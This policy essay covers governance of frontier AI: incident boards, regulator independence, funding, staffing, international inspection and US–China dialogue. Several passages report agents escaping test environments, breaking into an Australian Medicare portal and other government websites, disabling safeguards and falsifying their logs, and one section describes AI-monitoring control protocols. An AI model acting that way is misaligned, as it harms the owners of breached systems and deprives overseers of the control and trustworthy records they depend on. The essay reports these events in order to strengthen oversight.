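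Congress could settle the matter by basing the board's remit on what the AI system did instead of whom it harmed. It might investigate whenever an agent left its authorised environment or seriously interfered with monitoring. This would cover the breach of the Australian portal, which belonged to neither the US government nor an American company. It would also cover an agent that disabled its developer's own safeguards without hacking anyone else.

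On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival bill in the House, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the board's remit as significant incidents affecting US organisations, which is easier to apply to Hugging Face. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation. The board would have no enforcement power and would not assign civil or criminal liability. The bill came with others, including one on securing the AI agents that federal agencies use, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

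The House bill has support from both parties, but placing the investigators in CISA could become a problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA write the rules on shutting systems down, so if Congress passed both bills, the investigators would work inside an agency whose mistakes they might have to expose, much as the NTSB once did. Like the other federal bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

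### Candour and liability

An engineer who explains a mistake to investigators may help the people suing the company. Federal law reduces this risk in NTSB investigations by preventing litigants from using the agency's reports, including its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in civil suits for damages. But the NTSB's rules still let courts see its investigators' factual reports, and lawyers can obtain the company's records and question its staff.

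An AI law should keep that division by protecting the board's conclusions, and perhaps what staff tell it in interviews, while leaving logs and emails that existed before the investigation available to courts. If handing a document to investigators made it confidential, a developer would hand over everything embarrassing to keep it out of court.

Copying the aviation rule word for word could also leave a gap, because the rule concerns suits for damages, while California's suit against OpenAI seeks court-ordered changes and the company's profits. Congress would have to decide whether a state could use the board's conclusions in a case like that.

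When a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB lets the FBI lead the investigation. A break-in by an AI agent looks like a crime even if no person intended it, so the same rule could send most serious AI incidents to prosecutors. Employees would then have good reason to stay silent. The safety board should lead the investigation until there is evidence that a person meant the system to do harm.

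### What to publish

A public report lets other developers fix the same weakness, but attackers may also use it to exploit that weakness. Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, argues in Common Dreams that reports can share lessons without revealing sensitive details. This is usually possible with a software flaw, which the owner can repair before publication. It is harder when the lesson is a general method that works on many systems.

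Publishing an AI incident report carries a risk that aviation reports do not, because the systems under investigation can read it, as OpenAI's agents read the paper about their test. METR's report explains in some detail how agents learned to falsify their logs. Developers need that information to build better logs, but future models may also find it online or in their training data. Investigators could share the details of how the agents did it only with developers and regulators, and tell the public what the agents achieved and how often.

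Trade secrets need a different test. Details of how OpenAI trained its prototype may be commercially valuable, but they could also explain why the agents behaved as they did. Aviation law lets the NTSB disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. It also bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though the board can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could hear the company's objections, decide for itself what to remove, and state in the report what kind of information it removed.

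## Independence, staff and money

The Trump administration could dismiss the Cyber Safety Review Board's members because the board existed only by executive order. If Congress creates an AI authority by statute, a president cannot abolish it without Congress. But since June 2026, Congress has had much less power to stop a president from firing the authority's leaders.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on commissioners

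For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected many regulators by allowing the president to remove commissioners only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members without alleging such a cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

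On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump had removed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had let Congress protect the commission's members from removal without cause. It treated making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI authority that set safety standards and fined developers would be using powers of this kind.

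The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her job while her lawsuit continued. Roberts relied on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). Congress probably could not extend this protection to AI supervision by placing it inside the Federal Reserve, because AI has no such tradition. The dissenters in Slaughter's case also asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble its predecessors to keep the exception, so giving it an unrelated job might weaken its own protection.

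A board that only investigates incidents has a better case for independence, since the Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. But according to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenters expected the ruling to threaten the independence of even the Chemical Safety Board, which cannot set safety standards or impose fines. They also named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of Sunstein's models for an AI regulator. Trump had already fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

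The ruling concerns the president's power, so states can still protect their own regulators. Members of California's Public Utilities Commission serve staggered six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote. California could give an AI commission the same protection.

### What could replace job protection

CAISSI, the American centre that tests AI models, shows what can happen to a body without protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's earlier name. Officials acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.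 The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre had little influence in June, when the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that the decision resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A law could require officials to publish the centre's technical findings alongside any such order, so the public could see when politicians had overruled those findings.

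Sunstein suggests that, as a substitute for legal independence, the president publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. He acknowledges that nobody could enforce this promise. Breaking it might embarrass the president who made it, but the next president would not have made any such promise.

Congress can still control how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote. If three of five commissioners belonged to the president's party and a decision needed four votes, they could not act alone. With staggered terms, a president who wanted to replace all the commissioners at once would have to do so openly, by firing them.

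Losing a quorum can also paralyse a regulator. In January 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with two members, one short of a quorum, and unable to decide cases for most of that year. If developers needed an AI commission's permission to run a model, a commission without a quorum would keep new models switched off. If they could instead run a model until ordered to stop, nobody could give the order. Congress could let the chair alone issue a short emergency order and require a wider vote to extend it.

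Dedicated funding protects a regulator better from a hostile Congress than from a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

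Binding standards are probably the most useful substitute for independence, because they leave fewer decisions to officials who might give in to pressure. A statute could require the authority to suspend a model whenever an agent escapes its test environment. US judges can order an agency to do what a law requires, but since a 1985 Supreme Court decision they have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce. If legislators wanted courts to correct inaction as well as overreach, they would need to write that into the law and specify who could sue.

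### Promoting and regulating at once

A regulator can also lose its independence when it has to promote the industry it regulates. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Work on an update in 1964 and 1965 suggested that the toll could reach 45,000, but the commission did not release those findings until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted the safety rules it was defending.

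Congress split the commission in October 1974. Regulation went to the new NRC, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split reduced the conflict without removing it. In late 2001, NRC staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. That inspection led to the discovery of the hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had delayed largely to reduce the financial cost to the owner.

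Several AI proposals would recreate the double duty of promoting and regulating an industry. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department, whose mission, as Transformer quotes it, is to "create the conditions for economic growth". Some House members have considered moving CAISSI to another department, such as Energy, War or State. Hawley's bill would also use the Energy Department, which inherited the old nuclear commission's promotional role and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids the problem, because Homeland Security has no general duty to help the AI industry grow.

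Britain has a mild version of the same arrangement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology contains the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its annual report lists AISI's tests alongside a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI. This matters less while AISI has no power over developers. If Parliament gave AISI the power to stop a model, one minister could be responsible for both the order and an investment in the company that received it.

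### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules for its benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result of regulation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, connects his theory with Amodei's proposals to slow AI development.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until earlier this year, has made the accusation most prominently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called the proposed industry-funded regulator "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. He expects models to wait for tests while Chinese developers move ahead.

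Other critics focus on who would do the testing. Hot Air claims that outside auditors are legally but not functionally separate from Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which has argued for a stronger CAISSI.

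Those connections are a good reason for evaluators to disclose their funding, but they do not show that METR has been lenient. METR's best-known investigation was of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, so an equally critical report on Anthropic would be a better test of its independence.

The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the executives who manage it would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt Anthropic's models.

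Amodei has replied to another critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing decisions that were costly for Anthropic, including supporting California's SB 53, delaying Mythos, clashing with the Department of War and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. According to his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and wants developers to remain liable for negligence. A company that wanted rules only to protect itself would usually ask for such a ban and for protection from negligence claims.

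Calvin's best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He says it would have displaced significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a developer's model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, and lawmakers should judge the company by the bill text it supports. Critics such as Sacks have interests too. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups benefit when regulation is light.

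Whether or not Amodei is sincere, Congress can reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and having government staff do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Government testers may still hope to work for a developer later. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An AI authority could bar departing staff for a year or two from joining a developer they had supervised. A longer ban would protect the public better but discourage experts from joining the authority.

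### Staff and pay

Congress gave the American testing centre, CAISI, $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million this year because it also has a loan from another government fund. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and over three times as many staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives AISI's total government backing as £360 million.

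DSIT reports that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models. If Transformer's ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30 such staff. The table compares these bodies with older regulators, using approximate 2024 figures for the last three.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Roughly 30 technical staff, estimated | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
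| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | About $80–90 million |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including staff who promote AI | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | 2,800 | $940 million |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office only (US) | 7,500 | $1.7 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration, all products (US) | 19,000 | $7 billion |

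The older agencies supervise far more businesses, so their total size is a poor guide to what an AI authority needs. The NRC has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 commercial reactors, although many of those employees work in other areas, such as waste and medical uses of radiation. CAISI has about six technical staff for each of the five leading developers.

Agencies with more staff do seem to find more problems. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported others privately, so this evidence is only suggestive. Capacity matters even more when a law sets a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would have CAISSI test models before release but let developers release them if it did not finish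 in time.

Access to AI models is also a problem for CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would write the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the think tank IFP, CISA still could not use Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected organisations.

Government pay makes recruitment difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of anticipating dangers from its models, at $555,000 plus shares. AISI has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000.

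Some experts accept the lower pay, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is CAISI's head of AI safety. But researchers who give up high salaries for public service will also want job security, and Burns's removal after four days gives them reason to doubt they would have it.

Congress has raised pay for other regulators. Bank supervisors set their own salaries outside the main federal pay scale, and since 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000. Kratsios prefers short "tours of duty", which bring in people who know the latest methods. Such tours would also bring in people who expect to return to the companies they supervise, so short appointments need stricter rules on later employment.

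### Using AI to supervise AI

Even an authority with well-paid staff could not review everything AI agents do. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that checking the result of a task is not enough, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Suppose one developer's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take over 3,300 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 400 people.

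An authority will therefore have to use AI and limit the damage if that AI is wrong. Redwood Research tested one approach in 2023. GPT-4 wrote computer programs and sometimes tried to hide a flaw in them, while the weaker GPT-3.5, which the researchers assumed was trustworthy, rated how suspicious each program looked. Rewriting or checking the most suspicious programs made hidden flaws much less likely to get through. A weaker model is less able to plan a deception, but as the gap between the models grows, it may no longer understand the work it checks.

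Using models from several developers as monitors gives less protection than independent checks would, because the models often make the same mistakes. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two monitors each missed 10% of dangerous actions, and half of the actions missed by one were also missed by the other, 5% of dangerous actions would get past both, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. Random checks by people therefore need to include actions that both monitors passed.

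The authority also needs to control its tools. If it rents a developer's model over the internet, the developer might see the inspectors' questions, change the model or cut off access. Running a fixed copy on government computers would be safer. AISI already maintains its own testing software, Inspect, which is free for others to use and examine. But it still depends partly on the companies it tests, because they make the most capable models.

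It is reasonable to let AI sort records, search for patterns, suggest what to read next, and briefly pause an agent that crosses a fixed limit. A person should decide whether to close an investigation or restart a stopped system, because a mistake in either decision could remove the last safeguard.

### Who should pay

Funding a regulator through taxes keeps it from depending on the companies it supervises, but leaves it dependent on Congress. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would raise CAISSI's budget to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. According to Transformer, a House budget ceiling prevented lawmakers from including a larger sum.

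Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in exchange the agency has agreed to meet deadlines. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and its decisions became faster. Fees now fund about two-thirds of its work on human medicines.

Some evidence suggests that the deadlines affected safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, and FDA officials disputed the data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that faster access under the fee system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the harm came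 from the deadlines that companies received in return for their fees, and an AI authority could charge fees without promising quick approval.

Industry fees do not always make a regulator lenient. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the nuclear industry, yet its critics usually call it too strict and too slow. It charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review brings in more money.

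Fees from regulated companies are more dangerous when a company can choose its regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose between several federal supervisors, which depended on fees from the firms they oversaw. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got at least 12% of its income from Washington Mutual. The office repeatedly found problems at the bank but did little to make it fix them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. If five AI developers paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of the authority's income, so losing one would cut its income by an even larger share.

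A proposal in California would raise money through a surcharge on audits, so the companies that need the most checking would pay the most. But income would rise and fall with the number and price of audits. Suppose five developers each bought four audits a year at $2 million each. A 10% surcharge would raise $4 million, less than half of CAISSI's present appropriation. The surcharge would also give officials a financial reason to require more audits, and developers another reason to look for cheap ones.

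A fixed annual levy on large developers seems better than application fees or a surcharge. Congress could base it on revenue or computing power and require payment whether or not the authority approved anything. The money would go to the authority automatically, and taxes would provide a minimum contribution so that the authority could still operate if a developer failed.

### Round-the-clock cover at five developers

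An authority that worked office hours would have missed most of the attack on Hugging Face, which began early on a Saturday and ended on a Monday.

Keeping one post filled at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee who works 40 hours a week for 40 weeks, with the other 12 going to leave, holidays, sickness and training, provides 1,600 hours, so each post needs about 5.5 people. The estimate below assumes two people on duty at each of five developers, so that nobody has to judge an alert alone, and two at headquarters, one of whom can issue an emergency order. The other staff numbers are assumptions about what a small but serious authority would need.

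| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock duty at developers | Two posts at each of five | 55 |
| Round-the-clock duty at headquarters | Two posts | 11 |
| Daytime inspectors | Eight at each developer | 40 |
| Testing models and analysing records | One central team | 40 |
| Law, security and administration | One central team | 24 |
| Total | | 170 |

The staff would cost $51 million a year, at $300,000 a person for pay, benefits, equipment and offices. Computing would add $20 million, for a total of $71 million, which is less than AISI's budget and well below Obernolte's $100 million. Split equally among the developers, the total would be about $14 million each. Anthropic's share would be roughly 0.02% of its annual revenue at the rate reported in August.

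Having one person on duty at each developer instead of two would save about 27 staff. Each additional developer would need 19 more people, 11 of them for the two round-the-clock posts. The estimate also assumes that the developers' monitoring systems send alerts directly to the inspectors. Without direct alerts, night-shift inspectors would have to wait for the company to call them.

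## Systems and companies in other countries

An American authority could place inspectors inside the leading developers because those companies are based in the United States. Other governments have to protect their citizens from models that foreign companies train and run abroad. In September 2026, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier.

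### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

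Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

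OpenAI took 83 days to report the breach, including 29 days after its staff had recorded it. The government then took another nine days to tell its leaders. The delay appears to have done little damage, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. A reporting law would need to set a deadline and name an official recipient.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to share partial information early. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. According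 to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, and it reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

### What Australia could demand

Australia had no law that required AI developers to report such incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear at the inquiry (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), and a parliamentary committee has no practical way to compel a witness who is abroad. A government task force set out to check whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but government sources told the broadcaster ABC that they thought this was unlikely. Australia's hacking offences can cover acts abroad that have effects in Australia, so the larger legal obstacle is that prosecutors generally have to prove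 that someone intended the unauthorised access.

The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in, but a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable containment, with few standards to guide it.

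On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Frontier companies that want to operate there would have to manage security throughout development, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement included no draft bill, start date or threshold for coverage. The government had said it aimed to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027.

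The parliamentary committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, which the same firm summarises in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The report calls for evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, and suggests that offshore developers could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. It also recommends barring regulators from using information in certain compulsory reports to penalise a company, though they could still investigate independently. This protection makes sense for foreign developers, because Australia may have no other way to learn what happened.

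### Where a national authority's power ends

If a developer is abroad, a regulator's main threat is to exclude it from the local market. Australia can use this threat against OpenAI, which has customers there, but not against a company that sells nothing in the country. A small market also gives a government limited bargaining power. In 2021, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill.

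The regulator cannot inspect or switch off computers in another country. Services Australia could close its own portal, but only OpenAI could have stopped the agent. The developer, the data centre and the victim may also be in three different countries, so the regulator in each would see only part of an incident. Dependence on foreign computers also means that another government can cut off a service Australians rely on, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

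A country that strictly supervises its own AI developers is still exposed to risks from developers in a rival country. China regulates AI services for the public, but its rules do not cover much of the research and testing in which the 2026 incidents happened. Its foreign ministry has dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

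### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

President Trump believes that in this competition "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. If Trump is right, a useful safety rule that let China build the most powerful systems first could still be a mistake. A government that fell behind might also lose any say over how people use those systems.

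How serious this is depends on how much the rules delay developers. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each need four months to build a generation of models, and the American one is a year, or three generations, ahead. If a law adds a one-month review between generations, the American company completes 2.4 generations a year instead of three, and its lead disappears in five years. With a six-month review, the lead disappears in 20 months. If the review takes place while the company develops its next model, the lead need not shrink.

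The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of training their models on the output of American models, which the Chinese government denies. If the accusation is true, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers.

Export controls could also preserve the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement with China on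 safety, so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken. But controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are making their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind.

A lead in AI also does not protect a country from its own systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to an American company. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to avoid slow reviews and to seek limits that China would share, but it is a weak argument for leaving American test environments unsupervised.

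### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have discussed shared limits on AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

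Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in 2026. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments otherwise describe the channel in nearly the same words, but neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

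On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

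The incident channel needs an agreed threshold for sending notices. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government must first make its own companies report incidents, which no US federal law yet requires.

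The rules on nuclear accidents offer a precedent for a clearer duty to report. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Within months, countries agreed a convention that requires governments to report any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. Neighbouring countries can check for radiation themselves, but Australia had no such way to detect OpenAI's agent. Governments can also refuse to use a channel when relations are bad. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

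### An agency with inspectors

In a July 2026 letter, AI company staff asked for means to pace development. Rival countries would be unlikely to slow down together unless each could check that the others were slowing too, and several proposals would have an international agency do the checking. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect the most advanced AI projects. The 2024 Gladstone report also supported an international agency, which would track chips to detect secret training.

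The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors audit the records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. They use a fixed unit, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a country could make a bomb from. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

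Most countries accepted these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. They promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the equivalent of the countries the treaty exempts.

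Inspections limited to what a government declares can miss secret work. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at the same site. The programme's extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then created an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

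In 1992, measurements by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to admit inspectors.

A closer precedent for the United States and China is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, and the inspectors stayed for 13 years. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive inspections, but these missiles were easy to look for because they are large and the treaty banned the whole class.

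### Chips, data centres and training runs

AI has no exact equivalent of plutonium. An agency could count chips, data centres or training runs, each with a different weakness.

| What to count | How to check it | How a country could evade the count |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, visits | Smuggling or undeclared production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Splitting a run among small sites, or misreporting what runs inside |
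| Training runs | Developers' records, with inspectors repeating samples | Hiding a run or falsifying its records |

Very large projects are the easiest to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 90-day training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide.

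The computing needed to train a dangerous model also shrinks over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium remains a reasonable warning level for decades. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated, matching the 10²⁷-operation model would take only about 5,000 of the same chips after four years. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would regulate more ordinary businesses each time.

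Some proposals would regulate even small data centres. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for Britain, would require a licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second, along with hardware tracking and checks on customers. That is about 100 modern chips, which at 40% efficiency would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold would make it harder to avoid licensing by splitting a run among many sites, but an agency would have far more sites to inspect. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, has an even lower threshold and would cover clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

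Experience with export controls suggests that chips are hard to count after they leave the factory. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is less than half the number of chips required for the 10²⁷ run, but over 40 times the number required for the 10²⁵ run. An agency could start by counting chips at the factory, because very few companies make the most advanced ones.

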